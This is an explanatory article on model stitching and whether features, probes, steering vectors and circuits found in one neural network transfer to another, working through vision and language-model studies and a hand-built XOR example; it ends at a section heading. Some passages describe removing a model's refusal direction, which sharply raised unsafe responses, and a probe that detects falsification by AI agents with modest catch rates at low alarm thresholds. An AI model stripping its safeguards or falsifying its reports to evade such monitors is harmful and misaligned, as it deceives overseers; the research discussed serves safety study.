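# Does a successful model stitch justify transferring interpretability findings between networks?

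## What model stitching is and which findings people want to transfer

Model stitching compares two trained neural networks by joining part of one to part of the other. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. The lists passed between layers are called activations. A researcher can cut the chain after any layer. The early layers then turn an input, such as an image or a text, into a vector of activations, and the late layers turn that vector into an output, such as a class label or a guess at the next word. A stitched model connects the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B through a small trained map. If the stitched model still works, A's activations can stand in for B's, at least on the task tested.

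Model stitching comes from computer vision, where researchers used it to test whether separately trained networks represent images the same way internally. Researchers who study the internals of language models now use stitching maps to transfer a finding from one model (the source) to another (the target), instead of repeating the work on the target.

### How a stitched model works and how researchers score it

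For an input x, the stitched model computes

B_late(T(A_early(x)))

where T is the trained map, or stitch. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, call A the sender and B the receiver. Training changes only T. Both networks stay frozen, so the late layers of B cannot adapt to what they receive.

The map T is necessary because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If you shuffle the neurons and rearrange their outgoing connections to match, the network computes exactly what it did before, but the late layers of any other network would receive meaningless input from it. Too powerful a map could learn the task by itself and make every pair of networks look compatible, so T is deliberately weak. In an image network, it is typically a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each point of the image without using neighbouring points. In a language model,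 it is typically one linear function applied separately at each position in the text.

The usual score is the stitching penalty. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) defines it as the stitched model's loss minus the receiver's own loss, where T is the best map that training can find. If the receiver misclassifies 5% of test images and the stitched model 8%, the penalty is three percentage points. The penalty is negative when the sender's early layers serve the receiver better than its own did.

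How successful a stitch looks depends on whether the hybrid is compared with the receiver or the sender. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) joined the early layers of GPT-2 small to the late layers of GPT-2 medium, two sizes of an old OpenAI language model. The hybrid's loss at predicting the next token was 3.08 (lower is better), almost the same as the sender's 3.07 but 11% higher than the receiver's 2.77.

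### Features, probes, steering vectors and circuits

Modern language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector, the residual stream, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every layer reads from this vector and adds its output back in, so that at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. All communication between layers goes through the stream, which makes it the natural place to cut the model. The stream also has no preferred axes. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect coordinate 17 in one model to correspond to coordinate 17 in another, and any comparison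 needs a map such as T.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space, with more of the property meaning a larger component along that direction. Single neurons are poor candidates because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

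x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + c

Here the d's are the dictionary directions, c is a constant vector, and M is much larger than the number of coordinates in x. Training pushes the sum to match x while keeping nearly all of the weights f at zero, so that each text activates only a few features. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. One of its features is active on phrases such as "Nigerian Prince" and "spot a scam", so it is labeled as online scams and fraudulent emails.

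A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from a model's activations. Its standard score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, includes a probe for falsification. The researchers replayed transcripts of agents running on Google's Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to the activations at layer 27, where it reached an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC averages over all alarm thresholds, but an auditor has to pick one. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns trigger it, the probe caught 56.8% of the positive transcripts, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

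A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The best-known example is the refusal direction. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed it by subtracting the average activation over 128 harmless instructions from the average over 128 harmful ones. Adding this direction to the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small model, made it refuse every harmless test prompt. When a model's refusal direction was removed, the share of its responses to harmful prompts that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe rose from under a tenth to about half.

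A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a specific computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the output changed to "Sacramento". They also found a more direct shortcut to the answer running alongside this route. They estimated that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

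A linear stitch can carry features, linear probes and steering vectors from A to B because they are all directions, but it provides no similar method for transferring circuits. If T multiplies an activation by a matrix P and then adds a constant, the difference between two average activations, such as the refusal direction, is simply multiplied by P, because the constant cancels. The result is a candidate refusal direction for B, obtained without searching for one there. An SAE is essentially a long list of directions, so a stitch can transfer it in much the same way. A circuit, however, consists of particular components of A and the connections between them, and P converts activations at one cut without pairing A's components with B's.

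### From interchangeable layers to shared findings

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, built the first stitched networks, which they called "Franken-CNNs", to find out whether two networks with quite different weights capture the same visual information. Their receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Their senders were three similar networks, one trained on ImageNet, one on the Places collection of scene photographs, and one on a mixture of both. AlexNet alone gets 43% of test images wrong on its first guess. The table reports the hybrids' error rates on the same measure.

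| Sender's layers used, up to | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on Places | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Without a trained map, the error was above 99%. With one, the first two layers were close to interchangeable regardless of the sender's training, while the fifth layer of the Places network fitted much less well. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers hold generic image codes and later ones are more specific to their task. They also pointed out that if A's activations preserve everything about the input, some function from A's activations to B's always exists, because one can recover the input and run B's early layers on it. The existence of a map can therefore be informative only if the map is simple.

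Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test two extreme possibilities: that every training run ends in its own incompatible internals (the "snowflakes" scenario), or that all successful networks end up with roughly the same ones (the "Anna Karenina" scenario). Their results favoured the second. Pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights could be stitched at every layer with at most about three points of extra error on CIFAR-10, a standard small-image dataset. Networks that had learned features without labels could be stitched to an ordinary supervised network on ImageNet with up to five points of extra error. Stitching in early layers trained on 25,000 images even improved a network trained on 10,000. Bansal and colleagues read these results as quantitative support for the intuition that "good networks learn similar representations".

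The experiments covered only vision, and mostly pairs with the same architecture. A stitch can also discard anything in the sender's activations that the receiver does not need for the task, so adding a thousand random coordinates to them need not change the penalty. The paper presents this as an advantage, which is reasonable for its purpose, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to transfer findings. A direction that matters for rare deceptive behaviour could be missing from the sender or lost in the map, and a hybrid tested on ordinary web text might show no penalty.

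The step from stitching to transfer can be set out as an argument:

1. A and B stitch well: with a simple trained map between them, A's early layers and B's late layers do the task about as well as B alone.
2. So A and B represent the same things.
3. So what a researcher found in A holds in B.

Few researchers would state the claim so baldly, but recent work relies on something close to it. Chen and colleagues start from the assumption that if two models represent enough features as directions in similarly organised spaces, then interpretable features should transfer between them. Armstrong and colleagues go further. They complain that researchers build each tool for one model and rebuild it for the next, and they cite stitching as one reason to think the rebuilding may be unnecessary. They conclude that interpretability results can be reused across models using only a few unlabelled prompts.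 They base this conclusion on tests of each transferred tool in the target model, across 110 ordered pairs of models, rather than on a stitching score. How well the tools still worked depended heavily on the data used to fit the map.

Both inferences in the argument can fail. Line 2 draws a conclusion about what two networks contain from what a hybrid outputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, point out that two models can behave alike while using dissimilar representations. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that some stitches work by producing activations different from those the receiver normally receives. Even networks trained for unrelated purposes can sometimes be stitched. Line 3 draws a conclusion about how a network uses its contents from the fact that it has them. Armstrong and colleagues themselves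 call the earlier evidence on this step mixed, citing work in which directions mapped across model families often changed behaviour no more than random ones did.

### What it costs to start again in every model

The argument appeals because the alternative is to redo the work for each new model. How much that costs depends on the finding.

Labelling data is the main work in building probes and steering vectors, but transferring them saves less of it than one might expect. A label such as "harmful request" or "positive review" describes the text, so anyone who still has the labelled texts can run them through the target model and build the tool there. Armstrong and colleagues accept this for refusal, since the prompts that defined the direction in the source model will also define it in the target. Transfer saves more when the labelled set is private or lost, or when the labels describe what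 a particular model did, because someone would then have to judge the next model's behaviour afresh.

Training SAEs takes a lot of computing power and storage. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and required saving about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. For its successor, which covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes and trained more than a trillion parameters. Few groups outside the large companies could repeat that, so Chen and colleagues tried using a small model's SAE as a starting point for training a larger model's SAE.

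Circuit research has been limited by people's time. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. The work is now starting to take less human time. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used the language model GPT-5 mini for one slow step, sorting the traced features into meaningful groups. This cost between 3 and 61 cents a prompt, depending on the number of features, and the groups scored at least as well as human ones on automated measures of interpretability. On 100 questions of the Dallas type in Gemma-2-2B, GPT-5 mini recovered the intermediate step in 97. Patel and colleagues looked for the two-step pattern directly in the new model, without using a stitch. GPT-5 mini did less well on arithmetic, where its labels were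 too coarse to capture the structure already known to be there. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) still describes explaining a circuit, as opposed to locating it, as largely human work.

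## Deciding what exactly is claimed about the second network

Anyone who says that a finding made in A "holds in B" has to specify which statement about B they mean. Suppose a researcher has found a direction in A's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and adding that direction makes A refuse. At least four different claims about B could follow, in rough order of strength:

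1. Interchange: B's late layers can do the task from A's activations, given a simple map.
2. Reading: a property that a simple probe can read from A's activations can also be read from B's.
3. Steering: changing the matching direction in B changes B's behaviour in the same way as in A.
4. Mechanism: the same components compute the property in B.

A stitching experiment tests only the interchange claim. The hybrid doesn't include B's early layers, which affect only the score it is compared with, B's own loss (unless the map was trained by direct matching, which the next section covers). But the reading claim is about the activations those layers produce, the steering claim is about what happens when someone alters those activations, and the mechanism claim is about how B's parts produce and use them.

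Each of the three claims beyond interchange has to be made more precise before it can be tested. The reading claim has to name a reader, because without one it is almost trivially true. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in a standard transformer language model with smooth activation functions, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, which found no two prompts with the same last-token activations. Its algorithm recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations by trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. In that sense every property of the text is present in every layer of every such model. Models differ in whether a limited reader, such as a linear probe, can extract a given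 property.

Even within one model, being able to read a property from a set of features doesn't show that those features can steer behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an experiment on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that split a true/false probe into SAE features and ranked them separately by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features that ranked high on both flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

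Activations can also affect a model's output when a probe can barely decode the relevant information from them, so the four claims do not form a strict order. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions could change the model's answer, although a linear probe could barely decode the count there. In the final layer, the probe decoded the count well, but replacing the activations at those positions had no effect. Probing and steering also transfer differently between models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) transferred directions between three language models. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own probe, while the transferred steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect of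 the target's own direction.

The mechanism claim needs a definition of "same". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five possibilities: components in two models might do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at the same point in training, connect to similar neighbours, or occupy a similar region of weight or activation space. Components can match in one of these ways without matching in another. Trott tracked attention heads (the components that move information between token positions) that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models. These heads emerged at around the thousandth training step in almost every run, but their position in the network varied considerably more.

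### What a perfect stitch shows about shared information

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, worked out what interchange does establish. Let Y be the correct answer to the task, and let Z_A and Z_B be the two networks' activations at the cut. Write H(Y | Z) for the uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known. This is also the lowest cross-entropy loss that any predictor could reach from Z. The quantity

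I(Y; Z_B | Z_A) = H(Y | Z_A) − H(Y | Z_A, Z_B)

is then what B's activations add about Y for someone who already has A's. Almudévar and Ortega assume that B's late layers make the best possible use of Z_B and that the stitch may be any function. Under those assumptions, they argue, A stitches into B with no extra loss exactly when this quantity is zero, meaning that A's activations hold everything about Y that B's hold. The reasoning is that the hybrid receives nothing except Z_A, and no map can create information that its input lacks. If the hybrid does as well as B, A's activations must be at least as informative about Y as B's.

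The last step has a gap, because A's activations can be at least as informative about Y as B's without holding everything that B's hold about Y. Suppose Y is a coin flip, and A's activations reveal it on one half of the inputs while B's reveal it on the other half. A stitch that passes on A's answer where there is one, and "unknown" elsewhere, gives the hybrid the same loss as B, even though B's activations reveal Y on exactly the inputs where A's don't. The result still holds when B predicts Y without error, because a hybrid that matches B is then also perfect and leaves no uncertainty about Y for Z_B to remove.

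If a hybrid of two language models matched the receiver's loss, that would show that the two networks' activations carry similar amounts of information about the next token. But because language models always make some errors, the activations could still be informative about different texts. Comparing the hybrid's predictions with the receiver's on each input would help to reveal such differences.

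Even where the result holds exactly, it runs in one direction. The input to any layer stitches perfectly into that layer's output, because the layer itself serves as the stitch, but there may be no way back if the layer discards something. Almudévar and Ortega trained stitches both ways for 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. The two directions often agreed, but many pairs were clearly lopsided. They conclude that one good stitch establishes containment, and that claiming two networks are equivalent on a task takes a good stitch each way. (They tested no transformers.)

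The result also depends on the task, Y. If two networks hold the same information about a detailed task, they hold the same information about any coarser task whose answers follow from the detailed ones, but the reverse need not hold. CIFAR-100, an image dataset, sorts its 100 classes into 20 broader groups. Almudévar and Ortega compared pairs of frozen networks using both sets of labels, and with rare exceptions the same pair scored as more similar on the 20 groups than on the 100 classes. The most demanding task would be to reconstruct the entire input.

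Real stitches are not arbitrary functions, so the result also needs a version for limited maps. It relies on the idea of usable information from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), which counts only what a given family of predictors can extract. An encrypted message contains a great deal of information about the sender's plans, for example, but almost none of it is usable by someone without the key. For a fixed receiver and a fixed family of maps, Almudévar and Ortega show that

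usable information about Y that Z_B adds to Z_A = max(0, best stitched loss − B's own loss)

The right-hand side is the stitching penalty, with negative values set to zero. This is close to true by definition, because the family of predictors here consists of B's late layers, with or without a stitch in front. Still, it makes clear that a stitch measures how well B's late layers can use the information, and those layers may be far more capable than a linear probe. For example, an activation vector that lists two bits, a and b, stitches perfectly into the input of a network that computes whether exactly one of them is on, but no linear classifier can compute this from a and b.

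### Two networks that compute XOR

That property is called XOR, and two tiny networks that compute it are enough to show how the four claims differ. Both have two hidden units and use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

- Network A: h1 = ReLU(a + b), h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1), output h1 − 2·h2
- Network B: g1 = ReLU(a − b), g2 = ReLU(b − a), output g1 + g2

Network A is a textbook solution, with the same weights as Kang's introductory example in the university lecture notes *L2 deep feedforward networks*. It counts how many bits are on and subtracts a correction when both are. Network B has one unit for "a without b" and another for "b without a", and adds their outputs.

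The linear map T(h) = (h1 − 2·h2, 0) stitches A into B, and the linear map T(g) = (g1 + g2, 0) stitches B into A.

| Input (a, b) | A's hidden units (h1, h2) | B's hidden units (g1, g2) | A's activations mapped into B | B's activations mapped into A | Output of both networks and both hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
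| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The hybrids are right on every input, so the stitching penalty is zero in both directions. Neither network makes errors, so the information result applies without the gap described above, and the two hidden layers hold exactly the same information about XOR.

The two networks share no feature besides XOR and its opposite. A's hidden units take the same values, (1, 0), for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no probe of any kind can separate those two inputs in A, and B's feature "a without b" is absent from A. B's hidden units are both zero for (0, 0) and for (1, 1), so A's feature "both on", which is h2, is absent from B. There are 16 possible yes/no properties of two bits. A linear probe can read eight of them perfectly from A's hidden layer and eight from B's, but only four can be read from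 both: XOR, its opposite, and the two trivial properties, always true and always false.

The stitch succeeds because it doesn't have to reproduce B's hidden states faithfully. B has three hidden states, but the mapped activations take only two values, (0, 0) and (1, 0). Grant (2025) makes the general point in *Model Alignment Search* that a successful map needs to produce only a small set of activations that suffice for each behaviour.

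One might hope that direct matching, which trains the map to imitate B's own activations, would avoid the problem. The least-squares map from A to B is

T(h) = (h1/2 − h2, h1/2 − h2)

For (0, 1) and (1, 0), the map gives (½, ½), a state that B never produces. The map's input doesn't determine which of B's two units should be on, so the map turns both halfway on. B's output is the sum of its units, so the two errors cancel and the hybrid is again right on all four inputs. The poor match shows up in R², the share of a unit's variance that the map explains. For g1, the squared errors sum to ½ and the total variation around the mean is ¾, so R² is 1 − ½ ÷ ¾ = 1/3, and the same is true of g2. In the other direction, the least-squares map explains a third of the variance of h2 and none of that of h1, but the outputs are still perfect. Almudévar and Ortega saw the same pattern in trained image classifiers,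 where stitched accuracy was often high although one network's activations predicted the other's poorly.

The interchange claim therefore holds completely. The reading claim holds for XOR but fails for the features that distinguish the two networks. A transferred probe can make this failure hard to see. Suppose someone uses A's probe for "both on" in B by mapping B's activations into A and reading h2. With the stitch in the table, h2 is always zero, so the AUROC is 0.5. With the least-squares map, the probe scores (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally high and the other two inputs low, so its AUROC is 0.83. This looks like a partial success, but the probe now detects the absence of XOR and cannot distinguish "both on" from "both off".

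A steering claim transfers here if it concerns only the output, but not if it also includes the vector's label. Raising h2 by one unit lowers A's output by 2. The stitch maps that change to (−2, 0) in B, where adding it also lowers the output by 2. The effect on the output transfers exactly, even though B has no "both on" feature for the vector to change. In the other direction, the stitch maps both of B's features, "a without b" and "b without a", to (1, 0) in A. Each still raises the output by 1, as it did in B, but nothing in A corresponds to the difference between them.

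The mechanism claim fails, since counting bits and taking two one-sided differences are different computations. Even within a single network, correct output doesn't establish the mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR, then searched exhaustively for explanations of it. They found many parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and several valid ways to interpret the units of each part as logic gates.

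### Whether trained networks differ in the same way

The XOR networks are hand-built, and trained networks might not differ so clearly. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed networks with two layers of weights and no ReLU, which are simple enough to solve exactly. In any perfect solution, the hidden activations have a part the task needs, which can be stretched or rotated almost freely, and a part that carries irrelevant aspects of the input, which is nearly unconstrained. In one of their examples, the hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant while the outputs stay correct. A linear stitch can undo the stretching and rotation and ignore the irrelevant part, so it could connect two such networks perfectly even if they share little beyond the task.

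More encouragingly, the solutions with the smallest weights in their analysis contain no irrelevant part and are all the same up to rotation or reflection. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights also pushes networks towards representations that the task dictates, but requiring good generalisation or robustness to noisy inputs does not. Training may therefore make networks more alike than the task requires. But the stitching penalty can be zero whether or not two networks are alike in this way, so we cannot tell from it whether a given pair is.

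Trained image classifiers can differ in the way the XOR networks do. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained one classifier on CIFAR-10 images with added coloured pixels that gave away the class. On unmodified images it did little better than chance, but its deeper layers still stitched well into an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier when the test images contained the pixels. Then, for each training image, they generated a second input that the sender represented almost identically, and trained the stitch to reproduce the receiver's response to the second input. Agreement between the hybrid and the receiver soon fell to chance. The mismatch is worse than in the XOR example, where the inputs that one network merges at least have the same correct answer.

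Unlike the XOR networks, language models almost never merge two prompts completely, according to the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues. A feature of B is therefore unlikely to be missing from A entirely, the way "a without b" is in the XOR example. It is more likely to survive in A as a difference too faint or too tangled for a linear probe to detect, so researchers who use only linear tools would still miss it.

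A stitch is most informative about a particular property when the task depends on that property. If B's task had been to report "a without b", any stitch from A would have visibly failed on at least one of the four inputs. For a language model, one can measure the hybrid on texts where the correct continuation depends on the property, and report that result separately from the average loss on ordinary text. A good result would be evidence that A's activations contain the property in a form B's late layers can use. To find out whether B's own activations contain it, one still has to examine them directly.

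## Building the stitch: map, training objective, layers and data

Anyone who builds a stitch has to choose the kind of map, the training objective, the layers to join, the direction and the training data. Limits on compute often determine these choices. Chen and colleagues, for instance, trained their language-model stitches to imitate activations because training on next-token loss would have required running gradients through the back halves of both models. But each choice also affects what a good result would show.

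### Choosing the map

The usual maps are orthogonal, affine and nonlinear, and each kind includes the one before. An orthogonal map rotates or reflects the activations and preserves all lengths and angles. An affine map multiplies by any matrix and adds a constant, so it can also stretch some directions and discard others. The 1×1 convolutions in image stitches are affine maps. A nonlinear map, such as a small two-layer network, can also compute new properties from the ones it receives.

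A successful stitch shows more when the map is more restrictive. If a rotation is enough, the properties that account for much of the variation in A's activations also do so in B's. A successful affine map doesn't show this, because it may have amplified a signal barely present in A. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, found that in the later layers of image classifiers, orthogonal maps gave about the same accuracy as unrestricted linear maps fitted in the same way. A failure, by contrast, shows more when the map is less restrictive, because if a well-trained nonlinear map can't connect two networks, a linear one won't either.

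Using only affine maps also has a practical advantage, because an affine map with matrix P sends a direction v in A to the same direction Pv in B for every input, whereas a nonlinear map can send v to a different direction for each input.

A nonlinear map can also make two networks look more compatible than they are for this purpose. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched large, separately developed image models, including DINOv2, trained on 142 million images without labels, and SigLIP 2, trained on images paired with text. The test was to sort satellite images into 62 categories. When DINOv2's first two layers were joined to the rest of SigLIP 2, accuracy was 26.1% with a linear map and 51.7% with a two-layer nonlinear map. At layer 22 of 24, the two results were much closer, at 69.6% and 71.8%. Anyone transferring directions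 between networks should rely on the linear figure.

Part of a hybrid's accuracy may also come from the map learning the task. When Mai and colleagues cut SigLIP 2 at layer 22 and joined it back to itself through the same nonlinear module, accuracy rose to 68.9%, from 53.5% for a linear classifier on the unmodified model. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring this learning by stitching from a randomly initialised network. Hernandez and colleagues ran such a control for their convolutional stitches, and accuracy stayed low at almost all cuts, except some where the stitch had only a few random layers to undo.

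A stitch can also pass on too little information. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) describes stitching classifiers for jets, the sprays of particles that colliders produce. The stitch passed a single vector of 128 numbers to layers that normally process a whole sequence of vectors. A network stitched to itself this way kept between 29% and 99% of its performance, depending on the depth of the cut. Between language models, a map that covers only the last token could score poorly for the same reason, however similar the models are.

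### Task-loss matching and direct matching

Csiszárik and colleagues distinguished two ways to train the map:

- Task-loss matching minimises the average of L(B_late(T(A_early(x))), y)
- Direct matching minimises the average of ‖T(A_early(x)) − B_early(x)‖²

Here L is the task's loss, usually cross-entropy, and y is the correct label or next token. Some researchers use B's own output as y, so that the hybrid learns to imitate B, including its mistakes. Direct matching needs no labels, and for an affine map it is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution.

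Csiszárik and colleagues compared task-loss matching with direct matching on three designs of image network, joining pairs that differed only in their random starting weights. On one design, task-loss matching kept nearly all of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching did much worse overall and failed badly at several layers, although it worked fairly well at many others. They attribute this to least squares ignoring the receiver's decision boundaries, so that it penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether or not they change the prediction. They also started from the least-squares map and continued training it on the task loss. The hybrid's loss fell, but so did the map's R², because the map had improved the output by moving away from the receiver's normal activations.

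Hernandez and colleagues trained 16 small ResNets, a standard image classifier design, on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs with task-loss matching, at every combination of blocks. A sender layer stitched well into every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, with accuracy near 90%, although they had expected it to fit only the receiver layer at about the same depth and perhaps its neighbours. Activations from near the end of one network could enter another near its start, pass through most of its layers, and still produce the right label. Stitching from early layers into much later ones did not work.

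Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. Late activations may still contain enough information, either the fine detail of the image or just its class, which is all the stitch has to pass on. Or, in what they call the hacking hypothesis, the stitch may produce unrealistic activations that happen to trigger the right answer, as an adversarial image does. Both could be true, since a stitch can only trigger the right answer if it receives the class from the sender. To test the hacking hypothesis, they measured how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's own. Task-loss stitches were typically further away than directly matched ones, but not by enough to settle the question. The directly matched stitches also failed to reach high accuracy, even after thirty passes through the data instead of four.

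Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for hacking. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with networks of the same design differing only in their random starting weights. They then tested which layer each method rates as most similar to a given layer. This should be the layer itself within a single network, and the layer in the same position when comparing two networks of the same design. The table shows how often each method picked the correct layer.

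| Method | Within a ResNet | Within a transformer | Between ResNets | Between transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by the hybrid's accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by closeness of fit | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Task-loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the activations that CIFAR-10 images normally produce there from those that unrelated images produce. They then applied the detectors to the stitched activations. For most pairs of layers joined by task-loss matching, the detector separated stitched from normal activations almost perfectly (AUROC close to 1), even though the hybrid's accuracy was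 mostly excellent. This happened even with some layers stitched to themselves, where training drifted away from the identity map it started from, which was already a perfect solution. Directly matched hybrids were accurate only when their activations looked normal.

Direct matching also did well on a test closer to the reading claim. When Balogh and Jelasity degraded a layer's activations step by step, the hybrid's accuracy fell roughly in line with how well a linear probe could still predict the image's class. Average rank correlations between the two ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 across three datasets and both designs.

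Abnormal activations are a serious problem for someone transferring a finding. They mean the map has learned which unusual inputs make B's late layers give the right answer, which may have little to do with how B represents anything when it runs normally. A steering vector carried over by such a map could point in a direction that B never uses. A good task-loss stitch therefore supports the interchange claim and little else. A bad one is still useful evidence against similarity, as Balogh and Jelasity point out, provided the training didn't fail. Csiszárik and colleagues found that training from random starting points sometimes got stuck at a poor solution, whereas starting from the least-squares map worked consistently.

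The table shows weaker results for transformers. When scored by the hybrid's accuracy, direct matching found the corresponding layer in another transformer only 11.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. Neighbouring transformer layers may be hard to tell apart, since every other measure Balogh and Jelasity tried also did poorly. Still, direct matching has only a small advantage on this test in transformers, the kind of network that matters most here.

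### Small errors at the cut can grow

Even when the mapped activations are close to B's own, B's late layers may process them differently. Mai and colleagues trained maps between DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 by direct matching. The remaining distance was only on the order of 0.001 at the cut but substantially larger at the receiver's final features, especially when the cut was early and the error had to pass through many frozen layers.

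Their remedy, final-feature matching, moves the comparison to the end of the network. It minimises the average of

‖B_late(T(A_early(x))) − B_late(B_early(x))‖²

and, like direct matching, needs no labels. It greatly reduced the final distance for early cuts. The next table gives accuracy on the satellite images with DINOv2 as sender and SigLIP 2 as receiver. For comparison, a linear classifier on each unmodified model reaches 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP 2.

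| How the map was trained | Cut at layer 2 | Cut at layer 14 | Cut at layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct matching at the cut | 49.4% | 48.5% | 48.2% |
| Final-feature matching | 51.4% | 51.0% | 54.7% |
| Task loss from a random start | 25.1% | 62.3% | 68.6% |
| Final-feature matching, then task loss | 51.7% | 68.0% | 71.8% |

Final-feature matching beat direct matching at all three cuts, by 2 to 6.5 points. The gain was largest at layer 22, but the final distance had shrunk most for early cuts, so distance is only a rough guide to accuracy. Training on the task loss from a random start failed badly at layer 2, which Mai and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training a map through 22 frozen layers. A map trained on the task loss also learns about satellite images, as the SigLIP 2 self-stitch showed, so the figures well above 53.5% do not measure compatibility alone.

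Direct matching can miss important errors. If the map leaves a small error e at the cut, the final features change by approximately Je, where the matrix J describes how sensitive B's late layers are to each direction. Direct matching minimizes e without accounting for J, so a small error in a sensitive direction can do more damage than a larger one elsewhere. Csiszárik and colleagues saw a related effect when they restricted the map to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Task-loss matching clearly outperformed least squares, which uses its few dimensions for whatever varies most.

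The problem also occurs in language models. When Chen and colleagues used a directly matched map to stitch Gemma-2-2B into Gemma-2-9B, the hybrid had a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

Direct matching therefore only partly fixes the faults of task-loss matching. It keeps the mapped activations near B's usual ones on average, but the hybrid's output still needs checking even when the fit at the cut is good. Final-feature matching does take J into account, but it brings B's late layers back into the training, which again risks abnormal activations that happen to work. This doesn't seem to have happened in Mai and colleagues' experiments, since the distance at the cut stayed about as low as under direct matching. Athanasiadis and colleagues tried a compromise that matches activations at the cut and at every later layer up to the second-to-last. Their hybrids generally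 agreed with the receiver more than directly matched ones did, but no objective was best for every network design.

### Which layers to join, and in which direction

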